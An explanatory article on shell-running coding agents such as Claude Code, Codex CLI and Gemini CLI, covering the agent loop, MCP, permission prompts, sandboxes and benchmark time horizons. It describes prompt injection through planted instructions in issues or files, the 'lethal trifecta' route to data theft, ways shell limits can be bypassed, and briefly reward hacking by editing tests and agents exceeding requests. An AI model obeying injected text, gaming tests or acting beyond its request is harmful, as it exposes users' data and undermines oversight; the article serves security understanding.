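# Coding agents that run shell commands: their introduction, abilities and security risks since 2024

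## How language models came to run commands

A coding agent is a language model in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. It can edit a program, run it, read the error messages and try again, whereas a chatbot only gives its user text to copy into the program. Three of the best known coding agents came out in 2025: Claude Code from Anthropic in February, Codex CLI from OpenAI in April and Gemini CLI from Google in June. All three work on the programmer's own computer and files, which is a large part of why people began arguing about their security so soon.

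A command line interface (CLI) is a text-only way of working with a computer's operating system. The user types a command, and a program called the shell runs it. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini CLI* (2025) describes the command line as the rawest and riskiest way for developers to install and use commands. A shell lets the user do nearly everything the machine can do, not just the actions that a graphical program has buttons for. A single line is often enough to erase a folder or copy it to another computer.

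A coding agent usually works in a repository, a project's folder of code and settings, often downloaded from other people. The same disk is likely to hold credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that give access to an account or service). Programmers accumulate many of them because the tools that publish code or rent servers need them. Unless something stops it, an agent that runs commands as the user can access whatever the user can.

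### The agent loop

A language model on its own can only produce text, so it cannot open a file. Agents depend on tool use, in which the model requests an action, such as reading a file, and the software around it carries it out. This software, which programmers call the harness, also gives the model its instructions and returns the results. The model writes each request as text in a fixed format that the harness can read unambiguously. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses and described an agent as a model plus a harness.

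Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's harness works, using a small job as the example. A user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The loop then runs like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It holds general instructions, a list of tools with a description of each, an account of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user first, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request.
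2. The model returns a structured request to use the shell tool, with a command that prints the README.
3. The harness runs the command and collects the text that comes back.
4. The harness adds both the request and the result to the end of the prompt, then sends the whole thing to the model again.
5. The model either requests another action, which sends the harness back to step 3, or writes an ordinary message to the user, which ends the turn.

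The closing message may be one line long. The real product of the turn is often the changed files on the disk.

Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, the developer documentation for an October 2024 release, uses the term "agent loop" in the same sense, defining it as the repetition of request and result without user input. It adds that the model does not run the tool itself. Ordinary software handles the model's requests, which matters for security because that software can refuse them. It can show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow an action before the agent takes it. It can also run the command inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system places on the files and network addresses a command can reach. Claude Code initially emphasized the permission prompt, while Codex CLI relied more on the sandbox, but both products have since used both methods.

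Bolin mentions that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and the harness sends the entire conversation again with each call, because each request to the model has to be self-contained. If each round of the loop adds about k tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), then n rounds send about k(1 + 2 + … + n) tokens, or kn(n + 1)/2. A hundred rounds of 1,000 tokens each produce a conversation of 100,000 tokens but send about five million. OpenAI reduces the computation by reusing earlier results for the unchanged part of the prompt. When the conversation exceeds a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version so that it still fits in the context window, the most text the model can handle at once.

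Whatever the agent reads in the third round is still in the prompt in the ninetieth, unless shortening the prompt has removed it. This includes any sentence that a stranger planted in a file, which stays there alongside the user's own request.

An agent needs very little harness. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research project included in Barbaste and colleagues' study, has roughly 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, the shell. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks agents to fix real faults in published software, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose because the scores come from different models and dates, but it suggests that much of an agent's power comes from the shell itself. Claude Code has 43 separate tools, many of which a model with only a shell can imitate. Much of what larger harnesses add is safety controls,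 error recovery and cost management.

### From function calls to the terminal

The idea of alternating reasoning with action is older than any of these products. Barbaste and colleagues trace it to ReAct, a research method that underlies most current agents. A confined version reached the public in 2023. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began offering plugins to people on a waiting list on 23 March that year. These add-ons let the chatbot browse the web, run computations or use other companies' services. One of them, Code Interpreter, let ChatGPT write and run Python programs. On 6 July OpenAI began extending it to all subscribers of its paid Plus plan.

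Code Interpreter already had most of what a coding agent has, except access to the user's computer. It ran programs in a sandboxed interpreter on the ChatGPT platform, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT code interpreter for better coding using only natural language*. The model could work on files that the user uploaded but had no access to the user's other data, so a bad command might damage the uploaded copy of a spreadsheet but not the original.

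On 13 June 2023, OpenAI gave outside developers a way to connect its models to other programs. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced models trained to recognise when a question called for an outside function and to reply with a JSON object, a piece of text with labelled fields. For example, a developer might describe a function that looks up the weather. When a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model returns the function's name with "Boston" filled in as the place, and the developer's program runs the function. OpenAI's other examples included sending an email and querying a company's database, each a narrow action that a developer had defined in advance. A shell tool uses the same mechanism, but the model can fill in any command.

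On 22 October 2024, Anthropic offered developers a tool for running shell commands as part of a larger release. Its announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), was mostly about the screen: the new model could look at a desktop, move the cursor, click and type. Anthropic called this feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". The accompanying documentation listed three tools: one for the screen and mouse, one for editing text files, and one called bash, after a common shell. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also sold access to the model. It told customers that the bash tool returned commands to run on a computer, like those a user would type in a terminal, the window in which people use a shell.

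On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can use a computer as people do, the model scored 14.9 percent from screenshots. This was a poor result, though the next-best system scored only 7.8 percent. With more steps allowed, the model reached 22.0 percent. It scored 49.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The two tests measure different things, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the model could already repair a fair amount of software while it still struggled to scroll and drag. This helps explain why developers' next products used the terminal instead of the mouse.

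A month later, on 25 November, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced MCP, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Until then, anyone who wanted to connect a model to a new data source had to write a connection for that source. In MCP, a server makes data or tools available to a client, the AI application that uses them. The programmer Simon Willison described the first working version in his own *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). In that version, Anthropic's desktop app started each server as a separate process on the user's machine and received from it a list of tools, resources and ready-made prompts. Anthropic supplied servers for Google Drive, the messaging service Slack, the code-sharing site GitHub and several other systems, and invited everyone else to write more.

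By July 2026, eight of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined supported MCP. An MCP server adds entries to the list of tools in step 1 of the loop, and someone other than the harness's maker may have written those entries. Bolin notes that a server can also change its list during a conversation.

Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025. Its announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, described the tool as a "limited research preview" and the company's first coding agent. Claude Code could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, use command-line tools, and send finished changes to GitHub. Anthropic reported that in early testing it completed in one pass tasks that would normally take more than 45 minutes of manual work. In a post of the same title written that day, Willison (2025) saw value in combining these abilities, because an agent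 that can both change code and run the tests can find out whether the change worked. Willison also warned that a long session might cost several dollars.

OpenAI followed on 16 April with Codex CLI, announced near the end of a post about two new models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) called it an experiment and described it as "a lightweight coding agent you can run from your terminal". It worked directly on the user's computer. Unlike Claude Code, it was open source (Willison, 2025, *openai/codex*), so anyone could read the harness and the instructions it gave the model. OpenAI also set aside $1 million in credits for projects that used it. OpenAI uses the name "Codex" for several products, including one that runs on its own servers and raises different security questions from the program on a laptop.

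Google followed on 25 June 2025 with *Gemini CLI* (Mullen and Salva, 2025), an open-source agent that could handle files, run commands and fetch web pages, and that supported MCP from launch. Anyone with a personal Google account could make up to 60 model requests a minute and 1,000 a day for free. Mullen and Salva also promoted running the agent from scripts without human involvement. Permission prompts are of little help in that case because nobody is present to answer them.

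In the second half of 2026 these three are still among the leading agents, but they have more competitors. Barbaste and colleagues class Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Vibe, from the French developer Mistral, as the flagship products of the major commercial model makers, without ranking them. Among the independent open-source projects, OpenCode had the most stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity) of any dedicated coding agent, and Hermes, from Nous Research, was growing fastest. The lead changes much more often among the models inside the harnesses. By Willison's count in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), the supposedly best model changed five times among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google around November 2025, though he admitted that the choice depended "mostly on vibes". *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's site, identifies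 the key moment of that month as Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 running in the Claude Code harness.

### Instructions and data in one stream

When OpenAI announced function calling in June 2023, it warned that untrusted data in a tool's output could instruct the model to do things the user had not intended, as somebody had already demonstrated. OpenAI called this an open research question and advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have users confirm any action with real consequences, such as sending an email or making a purchase. In October 2024, Anthropic warned more bluntly in its documentation for computer use that Claude would in some circumstances follow commands it found in content, even against the user's instructions.

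In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, to make it act for someone other than its user. Willison, who coined the term, explains it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Willison named it after SQL injection, an old kind of attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command, the database runs any command in that text. Both attacks work because trusted and untrusted text are mixed. Database programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Language models have no equivalent protection because they receive everything together.

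The Codex loop shows how the mixture comes about. Bolin describes a prompt as a list of items in which messages have roles, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. The harness uses these roles to mark where a message came from, but the system turns the whole list, including the markings, into one sequence of tokens before the model processes it. The contents of a downloaded file therefore follow the user's request in the same sequence. Training a model to respect the markings produces a strong tendency to do so but doesn't guarantee it.

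Willison argues that this weakness comes from the same trait that makes the models useful, which is that they follow instructions in ordinary language wherever those instructions appear. A user who asks an agent to set up a project by following its README wants it to obey a file. If the README also contains an instruction that serves someone else, the agent has to tell the hostile instruction from the helpful ones, even though they are in the same document and the same kind of English. Models often do this correctly but not every time, and because their output varies between runs, an attack that fails on one run may work on the next.

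Many people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model into breaking its maker's rules. Willison objects to this confusion because a jailbreak mostly embarrasses the company that made the model, so a developer who equates the two may well decide that prompt injection is somebody else's problem. In prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never have touched the user's machine. Willison also distrusts products that promise to detect such attacks, arguing that catching 95 percent of them is a failing grade in web security.

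### Three conditions for data theft

If a model sometimes obeys the wrong instructions, an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, takes in untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and can send information out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in his essay of 16 June 2025, published nine days before Gemini CLI was released.

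A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's own MCP server. It could read the user's private repositories as well as issues, which are public reports that anyone may file against a project. It could also open pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people can see if the project is public. An attacker needed only to file an issue containing instructions and wait for somebody's agent to read it.

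The essay also lists fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025, with products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic in between. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. This left the model as vulnerable to malicious instructions as before. A company can block that route when it controls every tool in its product, but not when a user combines tools from several sources, which MCP is designed to make easy. A user might add one server that reads email and another that posts to the web, each harmless enough alone.

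Coding agents tend to meet all three conditions by default. They have access to private data, including source code and any credentials stored on the disk. They also encounter untrusted content, because programmers download other people's repositories, read documentation on the web, and ask agents to deal with bug reports that strangers wrote. Agents can send data out in many ways. A shell can start any program that uses the network, and from their first releases Claude Code could send changes to GitHub and Gemini CLI could fetch web pages. Willison counts even loading an image as a possible way to send data out, because the address that a program requests can contain information.

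A user can therefore block theft by removing any one of the conditions, but each removal makes the agent less useful. Anthropic was already trying this approach in October 2024, when it advised developers to keep the model away from sensitive data such as login details, limit internet access to a list of approved sites, and run everything in a virtual machine or container, which is walled off from the rest of the computer. OpenAI removed the third condition from the version of Codex that runs on its servers. OpenAI's *o3 o4-mini Codex system card addendum* says that the system loaded the user's code into a container, finished its setup, and then turned off internet access before the model began work. An agent without internet access may still obey a hostile instruction, but it has nowhere to send the result. It also can't look up an error message or download a component that it finds it needs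 partway through the work.

On a user's own computer, it is harder to identify every way data can leave. Bolin specifies that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A user may therefore cut the shell off from the network, then add a server that can reach it and restore the third condition without noticing. The three conditions also concern only theft. An attacker who wants to destroy files doesn't need private data or a way to send it out, only an agent that reads a page containing malicious instructions and has permission to delete files.

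## What command-line access lets a model do on a user's computer

Even an ordinary request, such as fixing a failing test, uses most of the access that a command line provides. Suppose a programmer maintains the software for a small online shop. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks whether the result is correct. One of the shop's tests, which checks that a discount ends at midnight on the advertised day, has started to fail. The programmer opens a terminal in the project's folder, starts a coding agent and asks it to fix the test and commit the change (record it in the project's history). In May 2025 Anthropic was already advertising that Claude Code could do this sort of work "while you grab coffee", from reading the fault report to submitting the repair.

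### Fixing one failing test

The agent starts by searching the project for the name of the test, using plain text search. Barbaste and colleagues found that all eleven of their harnesses search by matching words and file names. None looks up code by a numerical representation of its meaning, as many document-search products do. The search uses permission to list and read files, and it covers the whole folder, so a matching line can come from a file the programmer forgot about years ago.

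Next the agent reads the test, the code that calculates discounts and a settings file that gives the shop's time zone. It still needs only read access, but the settings file may also contain the password to the shop's database. If the model runs on its maker's servers, the agent sends whatever it reads to them over the internet as part of the next prompt.

Then it runs the test, which requires permission to execute programs. The short command starts the test, which loads the shop's own code, which in turn loads code written by other people. Any of this code can open files or contact a server while it runs. The test may well connect to a database using the password from the settings file.

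The error message shows that the discount follows the server's clock instead of the shop's time zone. The agent edits two lines of code, which requires write access. The same access would have let it edit the test to expect the wrong answer.

The corrected code relies on a time-zone package that this computer lacks, so the agent runs a package manager, a program that downloads and installs published code. This step uses the network and writes files that the programmer may never look at. It often runs some of the downloaded code too, because many package managers let a package run its own setup program during installation. Installing one package can also bring in dozens of others that it depends on.

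The agent reruns the test, again using permission to execute, and this time the downloaded code runs too. The test passes.

Finally, the agent commits the change under the programmer's name using Git, the program that most software projects use to keep their history. The commit stays on the laptop until someone pushes it, which means sending it to the copy that colleagues share. Pushing requires network access and a credential. The programmer didn't ask for a push, but if Git has saved the credential, the agent could push without anyone typing a password.

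### A command inherits the user's rights

An operating system limits what a program may do mainly according to the account it runs under. When the programmer starts the agent, the harness runs under the programmer's account. The harness starts a shell, and the shell starts the test. Each program normally inherits the account of the program that started it, and usually its environment variables, which are named values where programmers often keep credentials. When the test tries to open a file, the system checks whether the account may open it. It cannot determine whether a person or a model chose the command, or whether the file has anything to do with discounts.

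An ordinary account usually can't replace parts of the operating system or read another person's files without an administrator's password. These limits protect the machine and its other users, but they give the account's own user much less protection when a program goes wrong, because nearly all the photographs, tax returns and unfinished work on a laptop belong to the account the program runs under.

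| What the user's rights reach | An ordinary use by an agent | What the same access also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Personal files | Reading a specification in the documents folder | Reading, changing or deleting the user's other files |
| Credentials in settings | Connecting a test to its database | Signing in to any service that accepts them |
| Package installation | Adding a missing library | Running code written by strangers |
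| The network | Looking up documentation | Sending files to another computer |
| Shared code | Pushing a repair | Changing what colleagues and customers download |
| Cloud accounts | Checking why a server stopped | Altering or deleting servers and databases |

An agent's mistake can spread beyond the laptop when it has access to shared code and cloud accounts. A cloud provider carries out a command if the key sent with it is valid and the key's owner has permission to run it. An agent with an administrator's key therefore has an administrator's powers over the company's cloud servers, even if it runs under an ordinary account on the laptop. Git can restore an earlier version of a committed file, but it can't restore a deleted database, and agents have accidentally deleted databases more than once.

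Coding agents have gained abilities since the first releases. Soldani (2026) checked Claude Code's documentation on 12 November 2026 and, in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, described an agent that can also control a browser in which the user is already signed in, connect to outside services under the user's identity, publish web pages and schedule its own future work. It can delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in a single run. Of these abilities, browser control matters most for the rights an agent inherits from the user, because an agent in a signed-in session can act on an account without having seen its password.

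A user can write "leave the settings file alone" in the project's instructions, and the model will usually follow them. Soldani distinguishes such instructions, which are advice, from permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which are enforced regardless of the model's output. Soldani considers confusing the two the most common cause of losing control of an agent, though the handbook gives no count of cases to support that ranking. The distinction is sound because the operating system doesn't read the project's instructions, so a test can still open the settings file if the account it runs under has permission.

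### Why a shell is hard to limit

A fixed tool is easier to limit than a shell because its developer decides in advance what it can do. A tool for reading files, for instance, takes the path of one file. The harness can work out which file the path refers to, check whether it is inside the project and refuse the request if it isn't. A tool that only looks up the weather can't read the user's files.

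A shell command is a small program, written in a language with variables, loops and ways of passing one program's output to another, so there are many ways to get the same result. A rule that blocks the usual command for deleting a file won't stop a Python script from deleting it. A list of permitted programs can also be bypassed, because any useful list includes test runners and package managers, which run other code. It can also be hard to tell from a command's wording what it will do. A command to run the tests executes whatever the test files contain at that moment, and the agent may have just edited them.

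Part of this difficulty is mathematical, because Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out any procedure that correctly decides, for every possible program, whether running it would have a given effect. A harness can still recognise many simple commands, and Barbaste and colleagues found some harnesses that analyse a command's grammar before allowing it. But when a command starts an unfamiliar program, limiting its effects is more dependable. If the operating system enforces a rule that nothing may write outside the project folder, the rule applies to both the deletion command and the Python script.

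Adding fixed tools to a harness, as Claude Code does, does nothing to narrow an agent's reach while the shell remains among them.

Researchers have disagreed about how much freedom a coding model needs, as Barbaste and colleagues recount. SWE-agent, an early research system, gave models special tools for viewing and editing files. The CodeAct paper argued that running code can do everything separate tools can, so a model might as well write code for all its actions. A third system, Agentless, followed a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair, with no free-running agent. Its reported results were competitive with those of agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the software-repair test.

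Agentless is good evidence that a well-defined repair doesn't always need a general shell. But a fixed sequence has no step for a missing package unless its designer thought of one. The shop's programmer wants an agent that can handle unexpected problems, and that ability is the hardest to restrict.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of this ability is the 50 percent time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

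METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. With t for the human time and h for the time horizon, the curve has the form

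P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is exactly one half, whatever the value of b. If b were 1, the agent would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 20 percent of the time on tasks four times as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and METR reports that agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with that last group.

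METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision published in January with 228 tasks instead of 170, gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
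| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

Anthropic released Claude Code together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the first version of the product had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a skilled person, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

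The two figures in that comparison come from different tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November figure comes from new, harder tasks. Also, in the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

Two outside analyses from late 2026 suggest how reliable the numbers are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler, adjusted the human times to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. If the same held for the November tasks,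 the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested whether the time a task takes a human is a good guide to its difficulty for a model. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Models therefore found it much easier to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress since early 2025 is more impressive than the same proportional increase in task length would have been in 2023, because all of it falls in the range where difficulty climbs steadily.

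Terminal-Bench is closer to the shop example, because an agent does all its work on a command line. Each task gives the agent a written instruction and a container with the files and programs it needs. The agent might have to compile a large program from its source code or set up a web server. When it stops, prewritten tests check the container, and the agent gets credit only if all of them pass. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. It reflects both the model and its harness, the software around it, since the same model can do better or worse with a different harness.

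### Tasks from real work

Tests like these favour tasks that a computer can grade. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work because they are self-contained, come with complete instructions and require no knowledge of earlier conversations. It compares an agent's performance on them to that of a new hire or freelancer. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

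METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' work, in which coding agents do much of the programming. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. On 18 November, the company published more detailed measurements in a second *Research acceleration* post (2026).

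EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents working without human help finished an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

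A success rate below half on jobs of two to four hours looks surprisingly low next to a horizon of 27 hours. The futurist Ramez Naam emphasized this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He used a general index of AI ability to estimate the METR horizons of the models inside OpenAI and Google, at 80 percent success instead of 50. His estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own data implied.

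The size of those multiples depends on the conversion between the two measures, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible for anyone. The gap itself is easier to believe, because OpenAI's researchers hand over jobs that depend on unfinished code and unwritten expectations, and OpenAI counts a task as done only if nobody had to step in. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a compatible result from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six models tested on Epoch's own work tasks met the standard it expects of an employee, although the two in the title lead its index of AI ability.

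OpenAI's figures are more useful for deciding how closely to watch an agent, and they also show how quickly the work is growing. Researchers there use agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, which produces more commands than anyone can read. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports spending of up to $23,000 a day on these agents.

### Success and staying within the request

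These measures all show whether the agent finished the task, but not whether it stayed within the request. If the shop's agent had fixed the discount, then upgraded every other package in the project and pushed the result to the company's shared code, the failing test would now pass, and an automatic check of that test would record a success.

METR uses software and human reviewers to search the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the intended work, such as by changing the test instead of the code. The reviewers then correct the score. An agent that does the intended work but also reads a private file along the way hasn't reward hacked, so its run still counts as a success.

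Soldani recommends that a request to an agent state the outcome, the context, the boundaries and the evidence that will show the work is done. In benchmarks, the instruction gives the outcome and context, and the grading provides the evidence. The boundaries mostly come from the container, which holds no family photographs or company passwords, so an agent has few chances to violate a boundary that would matter on a laptop.

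Benchmark scores also don't show how much damage a failed run does. If an agent's horizon is 27 hours, it fails about half of all tasks of that length, and each failure scores zero whether the agent stopped without doing damage or wrecked its container. METR or anyone else running the benchmark can start a new container, but a programmer whose agent fails halfway through a repair is left with whatever it has changed, installed or deleted.

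Longer tasks also make a rare mistake more likely. Suppose each command has a chance p of doing something outside the request, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such command in n is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is about 1 percent in a session of ten commands and about 63 percent in a session of a thousand. Real mistakes aren't independent, and better models may make fewer of them. But p would have to fall as fast as sessions lengthen to keep the risk per session constant. A time horizon measures only how long the tasks have become, so it can't be used to tell whether p has fallen that fast.

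## Claude Code and the permission prompt

The most direct way to keep an agent to what the user requested is to have it ask before it acts, and Claude Code started out this way. When Anthropic released it as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025, the company promised an agent that would work on code while "keeping you in the loop at every step". Anthropic wanted to learn from the preview how developers used Claude for programming, and it planned improvements for the following weeks, including support for long-running commands.

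DevClass' *Anthropic previews Claude Code* noted that keeping the user in the loop could require a lot of manual approvals, and described two ways to avoid them. Users could list tools that were allowed to run without approval, or start the program with an option that skipped all the prompts. Anthropic had put the word "dangerously" in that option's name, and DevClass suggested using it inside a container with no internet connection.

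Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) announced two new models and the general release of Claude Code on 22 May 2025. Claude Code gained extensions for VS Code and JetBrains that showed its proposed edits directly in the file, and it could work in the background through GitHub. Anthropic also relayed a report from a customer, Rakuten, that one of the new models, Claude Opus 4, had worked independently for seven hours on restructuring an open-source program. Work of that length was already hard to combine with approval at every step, since few people would sit at a computer for seven hours to approve commands.

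### What needed approval

Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed the user's approval to edit them or to run most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) describes this default as read-only, with a few exceptions such as commands that only print text. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls the defaults "purposefully conservative".

The shop programmer with the failing discount test would see no prompt while the agent searched the project and read the settings file, even if that file held the database password. The programmer would see prompts before the agent ran the test, changed the two lines of code, installed the time-zone package and committed the repair. The design therefore guarded against unwanted changes much more than unwanted reading.

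In Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, the prompt for a shell command shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", with the command underneath. The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about commands of that form, or refuse it. Refusing without giving a reason ends the agent's turn. If the user types a reason, the harness passes it to the model, which continues working.

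When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, it saves the permission in a settings file in the repository and applies it to every later session there, which a user in a hurry may not realise. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. If the agent joins several commands on one line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, so permission to run the tests doesn't extend to other commands on the line.

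Users can also write rules by hand to allow an action, deny it or make Claude Code always ask first. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad ban overrides a narrow permission. Teams can share rules by keeping them in the repository, but this is risky when the repository comes from a stranger.

A shell is hard to limit even with such rules. A rule for shell commands applies to the command's text, and Anthropic cautions that it isn't a security boundary around the program the command starts.

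### Working with fewer prompts

A user who doesn't want to answer each question can change the permission mode for a whole session. Anthropic's documentation describes several modes, of which these four matter most here:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading, and commands that the harness recognises as read-only | Reviewing each change before it happens |
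| Accept edits | Also edits and common file commands inside the working folder | Reviewing the changes afterwards |
| Plan | Reading and exploring, with no edits to the code until the user approves a plan | Agreeing on an approach first |
| Bypass | Nearly everything, though explicit prohibitions still apply | Work in a container or virtual machine |

The second mode allows more than its name suggests, because the common file commands include deleting and moving files. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments where Claude Code can't cause damage, and organisations can disable that mode for their staff. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August an automatic check of the agent's actions would replace the prompts by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

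### Approval fatigue

People tend to stop reading a question they answer dozens of times a day. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* called this "approval fatigue" and reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3 percent of its requests for individual permissions.

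Many users had turned off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, 25 percent of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5 percent had written their own rule permitting shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter, such as the program that runs Python code, which Anthropic considers essentially the same in practice as allowing any command. The share of users with their own rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

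These figures are in some ways more informative than the approval rate, because changing a setting takes a deliberate choice. But they don't measure how many people were careless, since some of the sessions that began in bypass mode may have run in containers, as Anthropic advises.

Users who turn off the prompts do not necessarily stop watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people's habits changed as they gained experience with Claude Code. New users let everything run without approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session the share had passed 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns to around 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, however, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much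 more often".

People's reasons for interrupting Claude slightly weaken Anthropic's interpretation on security. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people were mostly managing the quality of the work. They most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). An interruption also comes after a command has started, when a bad edit can still be corrected but it may be too late to stop a deletion.

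### What an approval rate can show

Neither 93 nor 97 percent proves that users had stopped paying attention, because it isn't clear how many requests they ought to have refused. Suppose that a fully informed person would refuse a share q of all requests. If real users refuse a share c of those bad requests, and a share f of the acceptable ones, their overall rejection rate is

r = qc + (1 − q)f

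Anthropic's August figure puts r at 3 percent, but the other three quantities are unknown. A user who approves 97 percent of requests might face three bad ones in every hundred and refuse exactly those, or might refuse three in every hundred at random and so stop only 3 percent of the bad ones.

Probably fewer than three in a hundred requests should be refused. Anthropic says that most prompts are likely to be for safe, routine commands. In its February study, 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible, although that sample came from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, not from Claude Code. If one request in a hundred should be refused, a user who judged every request correctly would approve 99 percent, which is more than actual users did.

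The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive between March and August. The models may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and users who had switched to bypass mode were no longer counted.

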